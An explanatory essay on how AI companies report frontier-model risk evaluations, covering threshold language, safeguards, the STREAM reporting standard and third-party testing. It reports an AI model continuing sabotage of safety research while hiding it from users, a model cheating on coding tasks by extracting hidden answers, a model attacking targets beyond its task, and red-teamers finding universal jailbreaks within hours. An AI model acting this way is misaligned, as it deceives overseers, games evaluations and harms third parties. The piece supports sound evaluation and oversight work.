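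Much depends on what "many" and "hardened" mean. OpenAI's experts watched Astra build a working attack on a widely used browser in 29 hours, but the version it attacked lacked some of the public release's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public release. It also broke into a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Yet Irregular, which tested Astra separately, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Both findings can be right if OpenAI and Irregular use "hardened" differently, so a summary should define the word.

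A summary should also disclose any change in the wording of a threshold. Anthropic has rewritten its thresholds in more detail, and Mowshowitz worries about the new one for novel biological weapons, which considers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. A model that helped in some other way could stay below it. Anthropic has also changed its headings. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) called the first threat model "Sabotage", and by August it was "Misalignment in high-stakes settings", so anyone comparing the two ratings has to check whether they measure the same thing.

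### Not reached, not ruled out, treated as reached

Companies use several easily confused phrases to describe how a result compares with a threshold. OpenAI used all of them for Astra within a month.

| Wording | What the company is claiming | Example from Astra |
|---|---|---|
| "Not reached" | The model lacks the ability | AI self-improvement, High level |
| "Cannot rule out" | The evidence doesn't settle whether the model has the ability | Cybersecurity, Critical level, on August 7 |
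| "Treated as reached" | The company will apply that level's safeguards, whether or not the model has the ability | Biology and chemistry, High level |
| "Reached" | The model has the ability | Cybersecurity, Critical level, on September 1 |

"Not reached" can sound more certain than it is. OpenAI notes that its tests give a lower bound on a model's ability, since better prompting, further training or longer runs could bring out more than the testers saw. How far the model fell below the threshold also matters. Astra was below the High level for self-improvement in September, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra met that level in November. A reader who knew only that Astra had not reached the level could not have judged how soon a successor might.

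"Cannot rule out" is a statement about the evidence. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that early results and expert assessments were strong enough that the company could no longer rule out the Critical level. Without waiting for a firmer answer, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Less than four weeks later, it concluded that Astra did meet the threshold.

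"Treated as reached" describes a decision about safeguards. Astra scored above OpenAI's indicative thresholds on three of four tests related to the High level for biology. Two of those tests may have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between strong models. On one of them, Astra scored 63%, below the 80% threshold, and passed only when OpenAI counted its refusals as correct answers, which raised the score to 90%. OpenAI deliberately used this high estimate and concluded that, as a precaution, it should treat the model as High. It added that laboratory studies with human participants might change that conclusion.

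The system card is inconsistent about this. OpenAI opens its chapter on these risks by writing that Astra "reaches" the High level in biology and chemistry, but a few paragraphs later it says it is treating the model as High as a precaution. A journalist who quoted the opening would mistakenly report the precaution as a finding.

The simplest remedy is to state what the evidence shows in one sentence and how the company will act in the next. "We cannot rule out that the model has this ability" would be worrying if the company released the model with ordinary safeguards, but much less so if the next sentence committed the company to the stronger ones.

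### The safeguards and the risk that remains

A list of safeguards is of little use unless readers know where each one operates. In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with classifiers that block requests for help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this gap in its August report. It also raised its risk rating for existing chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the document. During those eleven months, the statement "our models have biological classifiers" would have misled readers about the contractors' chats, even if the writer believed it.

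OpenAI is fairly specific about the limits of the system that monitors Astra for unauthorized behavior. The monitor can pause a conversation, but it runs while the model works, so harm may occur before it intervenes. One of OpenAI's APIs does not have the monitor because the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time there. On another API, the monitor cannot automatically pause certain kinds of requests. Customers can use these details to decide how to connect the model to their own systems.

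The company then has to state how much risk it thinks remains. OpenAI said that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release under its framework. Readers learn from this that the safeguards passed, but not by how much. Anthropic rates the remaining risk with terms such as "very low" and "low". These ratings are vague, but they can change, and readers can ask why when they do.

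Mowshowitz sets out how Anthropic reached its misalignment rating. Anthropic divides the possible misalignment into three categories: known, unknown and present across many situations ("pervasive"), and unknown but present only in particular contexts. For each category, the expected harm is

*probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of that harm the safeguards fail to prevent*

and the total risk is the sum of the three products. Mowshowitz calls this an accounting identity. It is true by definition, but he doesn't know how anyone could measure the parts. The formula is still useful because it shows where the judgments are. If the share that gets past the safeguards could be anywhere from 1% to 50%, for instance, the answer could vary by a factor of fifty.

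The factors also depend on one another. Anthropic argues that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. Mowshowitz disagrees, because if such misalignment exists, the company's checks have already failed to find it. The last factor in the formula should therefore be estimated assuming that detection has failed, in which case the safeguards would probably work less well than usual. This way of calculating the risk seems right to me, whatever the true numbers are.

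Anthropic's argument supports a rating of "very low", but the company chose "low" in case the argument is wrong. Publishing both the original rating and the adjustment is worthwhile because readers can then tell whether a rating rose because of new evidence of danger or because of doubt.

The report also separates absolute risk, which is the total risk from the company's models, from marginal risk, which is the risk those models add given that other companies' models exist. Suppose three companies sell equally capable models, and their availability raises the yearly chance of a major attack from 1% to 3%. If any one company withdrew its model, attackers would use the other two, and the chance would stay at 3%. Each company could truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, even though the three models together had tripled the chance of an attack. Marginal risk is relevant to a company deciding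 whether to withdraw a model, but the public also needs the absolute figure.

### Who decided, and what would change the decision

OpenAI identifies who decided to release Astra. Its staff wrote an internal report on the safeguards, its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and its leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient. At Google DeepMind, an internal governance body has to approve a documented safety case before a wide release, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*. At both companies, the people who approve a release work for the company that will profit from it, so it is useful to know whether the advisers disagreed and whether management followed their advice.

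Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is somewhat independent of management, can request an outside review of a risk report. Mowshowitz notes that the Trust had not requested one for the August edition and thinks it should next time. METR has since reviewed two sections of that edition.

When a developer explains why it released a model, it should state the assumptions that would undermine the decision if they were false. Anthropic does this well in its misalignment argument, which starts from the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", such as the ability to plan harm without showing it in their written reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its later claims would fail if this one were false. Outside researchers therefore know what to test first, which they could not learn from a promise to "continue monitoring the situation".

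### Verdicts and evidence

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that outsiders need much more than a company's conclusions. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. She thinks the science of how people might lose control of AI is too young for anyone to "verify" companies' claims about that risk. There is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A model may score well on an alignment test only because training taught it to do well on such tests. Companies' claims are also usually too imprecise to prove or disprove.

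She therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust an investigator not to lie, but they could form their own view of what the evidence means. Cotra expects three benefits:

- **Companies could learn from one another.** Researchers at AI companies already read their rivals' system cards and risk reports, but these rarely contain enough detail to copy a method. Sharing it privately is difficult both legally and socially.
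- **Outside scientists could help to set standards.** They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, and they have less to gain than company staff from going faster.
- **People could judge the evaluators.** If an investigator publishes only a verdict, readers can't easily tell careful work from a favor to the company.

There is a good case for the opposing view that a short expert judgment serves most readers better. Mowshowitz reviews these documents regularly, yet he found the 186 pages hard to get through and apologized in advance for errors of interpretation. A legislator or a bank's security officer is unlikely to do better. More detail can also hide what matters. The Next Web considered the gap in the biological classifiers the most serious disclosure in the report, but most of the press led with the misalignment rating. People also rely on a regulator's judgment when they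 take medicines without reading the trials.

The medicine comparison depends on a regulator that has seen the data and on agreed methods for running trials. California has no agency that approves frontier models, and the methods are still in dispute. A verdict can also stay the same while the evidence for it gets weaker, which someone who sees only the verdict would miss. Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low" in August, but said it was less confident than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. Publishing the argument also lets others find holes in it. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR had no complaint about how Anthropic presented the evidence in February, but thought the argument overlooked a large acceleration of research before full automation.

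Short summaries also leave things out. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives the seven most important points about Astra's safety in about two pages. To OpenAI's credit, it includes the unflattering point that the model's written reasoning has become harder to monitor. But the overview does not mention biology or AI self-improvement, so a reader who stopped there would not learn that OpenAI treats Astra as High for biological and chemical risk.

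Cotra's proposal has limits, some of which she concedes. Investigators have little time, and companies will redact trade secrets. METR itself did not publish its prompts or code when it investigated the Hugging Face incident. Her case is also weaker for biology, where the detailed evidence may be what an attacker wants. METR's worry from 2025 that developers may avoid looking also applies here.

Still, the two views can be combined, because most readers need a short statement and specialists need to be able to trace each sentence of it to the evidence. Google DeepMind does roughly this, with full results in a safety report and a summary in the model card. It doesn't matter much that few people read the safety report, as long as those who do can tell everyone else what they found.

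### A vague summary and a specific one

Both of the following texts are invented, as are the model and all the numbers. They describe the preview of Larkspur 4 on February 1, 2027. The vague version comes first:

> We take safety seriously. Before releasing Larkspur 4, we carried out extensive evaluations across a range of catastrophic risks and worked with leading outside experts. The model showed some improvement in dual-use areas, but we found no evidence of unacceptable risk. We have put robust, multi-layered safeguards in place. After careful review, our leadership concluded that the benefits of release outweigh the risks. We will continue to monitor the model and strengthen our safeguards as needed.

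Every sentence could be true of almost any model. "No evidence of unacceptable risk" would be true even if the company had run no test capable of finding any. The specific version is about 200 words long:

> We assessed Larkspur 4 for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. We did not assess nuclear weapons, because we lack an adequate test. Biology concerns us most. The model reaches our threshold there if it enables someone without laboratory training to make a known pathogen. We asked 80 novices to plan the work, half of them with the model. Experts judged 9 of the 40 plans made with the model workable, and 6 of the 40 made without it. The study is too small to rule out that the model gives real help, so we treat the threshold as reached. The model fell below our other thresholds. It came closest in cybersecurity, completing 4 of 20 attacks against a threshold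 of 10. Filters screen all customers' biology requests. Two outside teams got past them in 3 of 1,200 attempts. We rate the remaining risk as low, because an attacker would need help with many steps. Our safety committee voted 5 to 1 for a preview with thirty vetted customers. The dissenter wanted a larger study first. Our chief executive approved the preview on January 30. We will suspend access if anyone finds a reliable way past the filters. A study of 300 novices ends on February 20, and we will publish its result before general release.

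This version gives readers enough detail to disagree with it. Three successes in 1,200 attempts is one in 400, and an attacker who automates the attempts could succeed many times. A reader might reasonably conclude that "low" understates the risk, or agree with the committee member who wanted to wait.

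## Reporting the tests so that an outsider can check them

Larkspur's specific summary reports that the model completed 4 of 20 cyberattacks, below the threshold of 10. To check that figure, an outsider would need to know who designed the attacks, whether the model could refuse, how long it had for each attack and why the company chose 10. These details won't fit in a 200-word summary, so they belong in the longer system card.

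STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) sets out what a model report should say about tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Researchers published it in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six categories and applies to *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A report gets one point for fully meeting a criterion, half a point for meeting a stated minimum, and no points otherwise. The points measure only the quality of the reporting, so a company could get full marks for describing a worthless test, though readers would then be able to see that it was worthless.

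*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) applied STREAM to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. The models are now old, but the reports show how a missing detail can mislead readers.

### What the test measures

The *threat relevance* criteria require a report to name the ability each test measures and the threat it relates to, including the kind of attacker. The report must also explain how much a score can prove and give a sample question with an answer. Without these details, readers can mistake a test of textbook knowledge for a test of the ability to build weapons. The Claude Opus 4 report included a private set of 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions". Reed and colleagues could not tell whether the questions required a model to recall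 facts or to plan. One sample question, with any pathogen's name removed, would have helped them judge this.

A low score on a test can also be stronger evidence than a high score, or the reverse. STREAM gives an invented example of a multiple-choice test on laboratory problems, on which science undergraduates score 60%. A model that scores lower very probably lacks expert skill, because the test is easier than real laboratory work, but a model that scores 80% might still be of little use in a laboratory. A reader who sees only the score may give high and low scores the same weight.

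### How the test was built and scored

*Test construction and scoring* covers the number of questions, the answer format, and how the answer key was written and checked. If people graded the answers, the report must describe their qualifications and how closely they agreed. If another AI model graded them, the report must name that model and state whether anyone checked its grades. Researchers have found that automated graders can recognize answers from their own model family and score them more leniently. A reader who doesn't know which model graded the test could mistake the resulting higher score for greater ability.

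The answer format alone can hide progress. OpenAI's o3 report included the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model must work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI used a version with a single correct answer per question, and both o3 and the earlier o1 scored 59%, so a reader would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology. SecureBio, which helped create the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

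The single-answer version is easier partly because it is easier to guess. With five options and one correct answer, a random guess is right 20% of the time. If any combination of the five could be correct, there are 31 possible answers, and the chance falls to about 3%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have reached its ceiling, the point at which better models stop scoring higher.

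OpenAI's report did state which version it had used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards. OpenAI also used an early set of questions that differed slightly from the final one, so the format may not explain the whole difference. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* lists a later score of 48% for Claude Opus 4.5, which is comparable with o3's 44% only if both models were tested on the same version.

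### Safeguards, versions and effort

The *elicitation* criteria require a report to state which version of the model the testers used, which safeguards were active, which prompts and tools the model had, and how much computing time and how many attempts it was given.

A model may score low because it cannot answer the questions or because safeguards make it refuse. A model that refuses a question about a pathogen may get no credit even though it could answer, and someone who later gets past the refusals will obtain that answer. The report must therefore state which safeguards were on and whether the testers tried to get around them. To earn full marks, it must also describe how hard they tried, for example in hours of work. It should disclose how often the model refused if refusals affected the result, as they did when OpenAI counted GPT-6 Astra's refusals as correct answers.

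A model can score higher with its safeguards on than with them off, as happened in two tests in an earlier OpenAI report. The training that makes a model answer everything may also have damaged its abilities. If a company tests and reports both versions, readers don't have to guess which scores higher.

A company may also test a different version from the one it releases. Testing often starts before training is complete, and a report on an early, weaker version will understate the risk of the final one. STREAM requires the company to state whether the two versions were identical and, for full marks, to estimate any difference in ability. Differences can arise even when the underlying model is the same. OpenAI's GPT-5 card treated safety results for the standard reasoning model as strong proxies for the Pro version, which uses more computing power for each answer, and OpenAI did not rerun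 the tests on Pro. That may be reasonable for a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, but it is harder to defend for a test of dangerous ability, because the extra computing power might take the model past a threshold.

Anthropic released its September 2026 model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has additional safeguards for biology and cybersecurity that Claude Mythos 5.1 lacks. Fable's scores indicate what an ordinary customer gets, while a score for Mythos indicates what someone might get by defeating Fable's additional safeguards. A card covering both forms needs to label each result with the form that produced it.

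Test results also depend on how much effort the testers put in. In another of STREAM's invented examples, a model scores 47% under standard conditions, 53% with better supporting software, and 64% if it also gets more time and the testers keep its best answer out of five. Each figure is accurate, but if a report gave only the 47%, readers would not know how much better the model might do for a determined attacker. The 64% could overstate what an attacker would get, because an attacker without the answer key may be unable to tell which of five answers is best.

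### How certain the score is, and what to compare it with

*Model performance* covers the scores. A report should normally give both the average and the best result, since one dangerous answer may be enough to do harm. It must also state the margin of error, how many times the testers ran the test, and whether they tried other conditions. Otherwise, a company could publish only its most reassuring run, and readers could mistake a chance result for progress.

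On a test with 33 questions, a score near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way, if the questions are a random sample of the subject, so a rise from 45% to 55% might be due to chance. Running the same questions ten more times would reduce the random variation in the model's answers, but not the variation that comes from which questions are on the test. Readers therefore need both the number of runs and the number of questions.

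Larkspur's 4 successes in 20 attacks are compatible, by a similar calculation, with a true success rate between about 8% and 42%. The whole range is below the company's 50% threshold, so the result is more reassuring than a reader might expect from such a small test. With 8 successes, the observed rate would still have been below the threshold, but the range would have extended above it.

*Baseline performance* is what the model's score is compared with, usually people's performance on the same test. The report must describe who those people were, how the company recruited them, and what time and tools they had. If they were tired or badly paid, their scores will be too low and the model will look more dangerous than it is. If there is no human baseline, the company must explain why and offer a different comparison.

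The Gemini 2.5 Pro report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts from the published literature. Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. Reed and colleagues disclose that the experts took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did, so that part of the chart overstates Gemini's performance relative to the experts.

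### What would have changed the conclusion

The *results interpretation* criteria apply to the report as a whole. The company must connect its conclusion to particular tests and state what evidence would have changed that conclusion. It must also predict how the model's performance might improve over the next three to six months, state how long its staff had to consider the results before release, and disclose notable disagreements.

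That last requirement matters because a company can run a test that has no influence on its decision. Suppose that if Larkspur's model had completed 12 attacks, the company would have decided that the attacks were too easy and raised the threshold to 15. The model would then have passed with any score the company was likely to see, so its actual score of 4 should not reassure a reader. If the company wrote down the threshold before testing and gave it to someone outside, that would prevent such a change or at least expose it.

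Companies that run many tests also need a rule for combining them. In STREAM's example, a company raises its risk rating if at least three of these five things happen:

- the model beats the average expert on two or more benchmarks;
- it improves novices' results by at least 30 percentage points;
- testers get past its safeguards at least 40% of the time;
- internal testing finds a major increase in the threat in four or more scenarios;
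- more than half of an expert panel thinks a safe release needs stronger safeguards.

An outsider could apply this rule to the published results and see whether it gives the same rating.

Companies have a fair reason to resist a binding rule, because a test may turn out to be broken or unexpected evidence may matter more. Reed and colleagues accept this and propose that companies publish an indicative set of results that would signal a substantial increase in risk, and revise it as they learn more. A company that departs from its list would then have to explain why, which seems a modest burden.

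### How the three reports scored

Two analysts independently scored most of the tests against STREAM. Because of time constraints, only one analyst initially assessed the Gemini report. All three researchers then met to settle disagreements, using a majority vote when they could not agree. They invited the companies to object before finalizing the results.

For each criterion, they recorded the best reporting in any of the three reports. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least in part by one or more reports, and 8 of those were met in full. No report met any of the other 7, which include sample questions, full details of elicitation and the evidence that would have changed the conclusion.

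The study counts 23 criteria, while STREAM has 28, apparently because some of them are alternatives. STREAM has three criteria for human graders and three for automated ones, and a test normally uses only one kind. It also has three criteria for reports with a human baseline and two for reports without one. If only one set from each pair is counted, the larger one where they differ, the six categories have 3, 6, 3, 3, 3 and 5 criteria, a total of 23.

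The figure of 16 of 23 combines the best parts of all three reports, so it is not the score of a typical report. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one laboratory test, but 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions. The best result for any single test was 11 of 23 in the Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report.

The study's researchers had helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could score the reports differently. They also chose three of the most detailed reports available, while some other companies had published no report on their flagship models or too little to score. The scores therefore probably make the industry's reporting look better than it was in spring 2025. But the companies had published their reports before STREAM existed, so the study cannot show whether they would have followed it.

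### System cards in 2026

STREAM anticipated revisions, but there appears to be no second version, and nobody appears to have published scores of 2026 system cards against the first. The evidence from individual cards and reviews is mixed.

OpenAI's reporting has improved in some ways. In 2025, Reed and colleagues encouraged the company to publish more about the indicative thresholds it used internally, and its card for GPT-6 Astra discloses thresholds for biology tests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company first ran two cybersecurity tests without production safeguards. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 42.4% on ExploitGym, up from 30.3%. OpenAI also acknowledged concerns that the model's exposure to old software flaws might have affected the results, and added new tests in response. Readers can tell that the scores reflect ability without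 the usual filters, and that ExploitBench can no longer measure improvement.

Some cards now carry dated corrections, which STREAM does not require. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected the token budget for one test in its Claude Opus 4.8 card from one million tokens (the units of text a model processes) to unlimited. A reader of the original might have thought that the model would do better with a larger budget. OpenAI updated the Astra card six days after publication to explain which alignment tests it had built after training, and to warn that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings. Anyone who cites a card should therefore give the date of the version they read.

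Baselines are a weaker point. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 posed no more chemical and biological risk than Claude Mythos 5 and chose its safeguards accordingly. For Claude Sonnet 5, its conclusion about automated AI research rested partly on the model being less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated test. These comparisons help show what a release adds to existing models, but they are only as good as the original assessment of Mythos 5. STREAM warns that if each model only has to resemble the strongest one before it, the absolute level of danger can rise without the increase standing out in any single model card.

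It may also be getting harder to say in advance which result would change a conclusion. *Section 2*, a set of notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes Anthropic as relying less on thresholds that rule an ability in or out and more on an overall judgment of risk. The model had already saturated many of the concrete tests. An overall judgment may well be more accurate than a rule based on tests that no longer work, but it is harder for outsiders to check.

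Developers are also coming to rely on evidence that STREAM does not fully cover. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of the public evidence, notes that Anthropic's conclusion on novel weapons depends on tests that need a lot of human work. MCNAIR knew of no new automated test for that threshold since May 2026. STREAM offers only preliminary advice on studies with human participants, which have problems that benchmarks do not. For example, a study may substitute a harmless organism for a dangerous one, or last a few days when a real attacker would have months. A card can therefore meet all of STREAM's criteria for its benchmarks and still include little information about the evidence that determined the developer's conclusion.

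Other organizations have worked on some of what STREAM leaves out. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* proposes that companies report how well their safeguards perform on shared benchmarks. Companies would give separate results for each category of biological risk and report how often the safeguards block harmless requests. For cybersecurity, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes a system card that reported the model's tools, the test environment, baselines and how the testers measured success. The test included simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. This suggests that much of STREAM could apply outside biology.

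### The burden of checklists

In a full STREAM record, up to 18 criteria apply to each test and 5 to the report as a whole, so a card with ten benchmarks could need 185 entries. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation Cards* that checklists take a lot of mental effort, make teams duplicate work and have historically had little uptake. Readers may also miss a worrying result in a record this long.

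Audit Cards, another proposal from 2025, record the circumstances of an evaluation, such as who the auditors were, what access they had and whether they had conflicts of interest. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews 68 papers and proposes a short form meant to be easy to write, read and find. The form lists a model's scores in a few tables, with a space for outside risk assessments. It makes missing information easy to see: the sample card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, has "N.A." in every space for safety tests and outside assessments.

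Evaluation Cards, despite the similar name, are a software system. Reuel and colleagues use it to collect existing results, link each score to information about the benchmark and the test settings, and flag what is missing. It gives four signals:

- whether the record includes the minimum settings someone would need to rerun the test;
- how complete the documentation is;
- who reported the score;
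- whether scores from different sources are comparable.

Researchers see the names of the missing settings, and other readers see a plain sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

| | What it records | Who supplies the information | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Chemical and biological benchmarks in detail, and the conclusion a company draws from them | Developers and their evaluators | Long, and not designed for human studies or other risks |
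| Audit Cards | The circumstances of an evaluation | Auditors | Less detail on individual scores |
| EvalCards | One model's results across many benchmarks | Developers | Little room to explain what a score proves |
| Evaluation Cards | Public scores from many sources, with their settings | Mostly software, from existing records | Cannot recover what nobody published |

Reuel and colleagues applied their system to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the system's 5% threshold in about half of cases. These figures cover AI benchmarks in general, and some of the records come from public leaderboards, so a setting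 missing from the database may still appear in a company's own document. The disagreements are still a good reason to publish the settings, because without them nobody can explain why two scores differ.

Automation reduces the work of collecting information, but someone still has to publish it. Much of it takes little work to report, because evaluators who ran a careful test already know how many questions it had and which safeguards were on. STREAM has a three-page template, and a company can describe conditions shared by all its tests just once. Companies could have filled some gaps in their 2025 reports in minutes by copying the number of questions or the experts' scores from the paper that introduced the benchmark. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, STREAM accepts confirmation from an independent party that has seen it. Running a new human baseline can be expensive, though, and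 STREAM lets a company explain why it did not run one.

The length matters less if the company puts the main point first. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government, starts with the purpose of an evaluation and the uses it should inform, before metrics, datasets and procedures. A system card could likewise open with the conclusion, the two or three tests that decided it and the result that would have changed it, and put the full STREAM record in an appendix. A company short of time should complete the record for those tests first. For each test, it should at least state whether the safeguards were on, whether it tested the released version, and what threshold it had set before seeing the score.

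## Describing what the third-party evaluators did

In its vague summary, Larkspur wrote that it had "worked with leading outside experts". That could mean anything from emailing a professor to letting a hostile team attack its safeguards for a month. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several things the company did before releasing its GPT-5.6 models in July 2026 that would fit the phrase. OpenAI surveyed 20 independent experts to help it set indicative thresholds for two biology tests. It gave SecureBio early versions of the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with the biological content filters switched off. It also had four private organizations attack the models' safeguards for more than a month. The survey may have improved OpenAI's own tests, but only the other two exercises could have shown that a model was more dangerous, or its safeguards weaker, than OpenAI believed.

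Larkspur's specific version was better, because it reported that two outside teams got past the filters in 3 of 1,200 attempts. A reader still couldn't tell whether the teams were any good, or whether they had an afternoon or a month. To judge outside involvement, a reader needs to know:

- who the evaluator is;
- who chose it and who paid it;
- what question it tried to answer;
- which version of the model it had, and which safeguards were on;
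- whether it could read the model's reasoning;
- how much time and computing power it had;
- whether it reported before the company decided to release the model;
- whether it could publish without the company's approval.

Descriptions of an evaluation need to specify the model version because companies reuse names. In August 2026, OpenAI released a new GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT, while users of Codex, its coding tool, stayed on the July version. Readers therefore need to know which month's version of "GPT-5.6 Sol" an evaluator tested.

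An evaluator's findings can depend on access to the model's reasoning. AISI placed GPT-5.6 Sol in situations where sabotage of AI safety research had already begun, and the model actively continued it in about 1% of runs. In 76% of those runs, the model reasoned about the sabotage but did not mention it in its messages to the user. An evaluator who saw only those messages could easily have missed the sabotage.

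Third-party evaluators often have little time to test a model. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). A team can run its existing tests in a week, but it will struggle to investigate a surprising result.

It can also be hard to tell whether evaluators reported in time to influence a release. OpenAI published one edition of the GPT-5.6 card in June, for a preview, and another in July, for general release. Only the July edition includes AISI's evaluations of the model's cyber abilities, its alignment and how easily people could monitor it. OpenAI says AISI had "early access", which doesn't show whether AISI reported before the preview or only before the general release.

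### Kinds of involvement

In *red teaming*, testers act like malicious users and look for ways around safeguards such as refusals and filters, especially *universal jailbreaks*, which work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. OpenAI let its four private organizations read the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations, and showed them immediately how its classifiers had labeled each request. Real attackers see neither, so safeguards that survive this testing deserve more confidence. OpenAI reported that it had mitigated everything these testers found before launch, but it did not name the organizations, so readers can't look up their records.

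AISI had similar help from OpenAI and found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the ones AISI reported, but AISI expects further testing to find more like them. A bank's security officer would learn much more from hearing that a skilled team can find a new jailbreak in hours than from hearing that the developer fixed every reported one, though both can be true of the same model.

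An outsider can also *repeat a developer's test*. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of AI developers, recommends this mainly for results that are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold. A repeat can expose coding errors, biased scoring or a score that depends on the exact wording of a prompt. The outsider needs nearly the same model, the original prompts and the scoring rules. If the original test measures the wrong thing, the repeat will too.

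In *independent capability testing*, evaluators choose their own tests. Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 197 challenges that involved finding and exploiting unknown flaws in current software and hardware, and the model solved 19. AISI gave it a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it completed in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Irregular judged the new model about equal to GPT-5.5 or slightly stronger, while AISI saw a clearer improvement. This difference suggests that the model improved more at some parts of an attack than at others.

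A *review of methods* examines how the developer designed its tests. METR did this in 2025 for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). It made recommendations about OpenAI's experiments and later published them, along with what OpenAI did in response. Such a review can reveal that a test meant to measure weapons skills measures general biology instead, but it won't catch mistakes in running the test. The Frontier Model Forum thinks these reviews are most useful early, while the developer can still change the design.

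A *review of a risk report* checks the argument from the evidence to the conclusion. METR published five such reviews between October 2025 and November 2026, all on Anthropic's reports. A reviewer might notice, for example, that the company has treated a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. The method's weakness is that documents describe how the company intended its safeguards to work. Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on contractors' chats for eleven months, and a reviewer who read only a description of the classifiers would probably have missed this.

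*Government testing* can involve any of these methods. AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities, attacked its safeguards and looked for sabotage. A government body does not need a developer's fees, and it may have classified knowledge that a company lacks, but developers still need to report its findings as carefully as any other evaluator's. AISI judged that the model could attack at least small company networks with weak security if it already had access to the network and someone had directed it to attack. It also warned that real networks are larger and more complex than its simulations. A developer would exaggerate this finding by reporting only that "the UK government found that our model can attack company networks", and would obscure it by reporting only the warning.

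AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. According to The Next Web, AISI switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers and found that the model sometimes attacked simulated targets outside the scope of its task. This is evidence of how the model behaves without the classifiers, and a separate test would be needed to find out whether they would have stopped the attacks.

*Embedded evaluators* work inside the company and can examine its internal systems as well as a finished model. Few have published results so far.

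### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and published an account in June 2026. METR wanted to measure the model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR uses more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

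The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

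The estimates differ so much because the longest tasks are the most informative about a strong model. When METR excluded the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of those tasks. If the cheating attempts count as successes, the model passes so many long tasks that METR has to extrapolate far beyond the length of any task in its tests. The lowest figure may be too low, since the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had not cheated on them. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

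METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, so its conclusion depends partly on the developer's own evidence.

The table compares METR's account with OpenAI's summary of it in the system card. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR lists the evaluation as a partnership and describes how it pays for such work.

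| What a reader needs to know | METR's account | OpenAI's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | METR | METR, with a link to its report |
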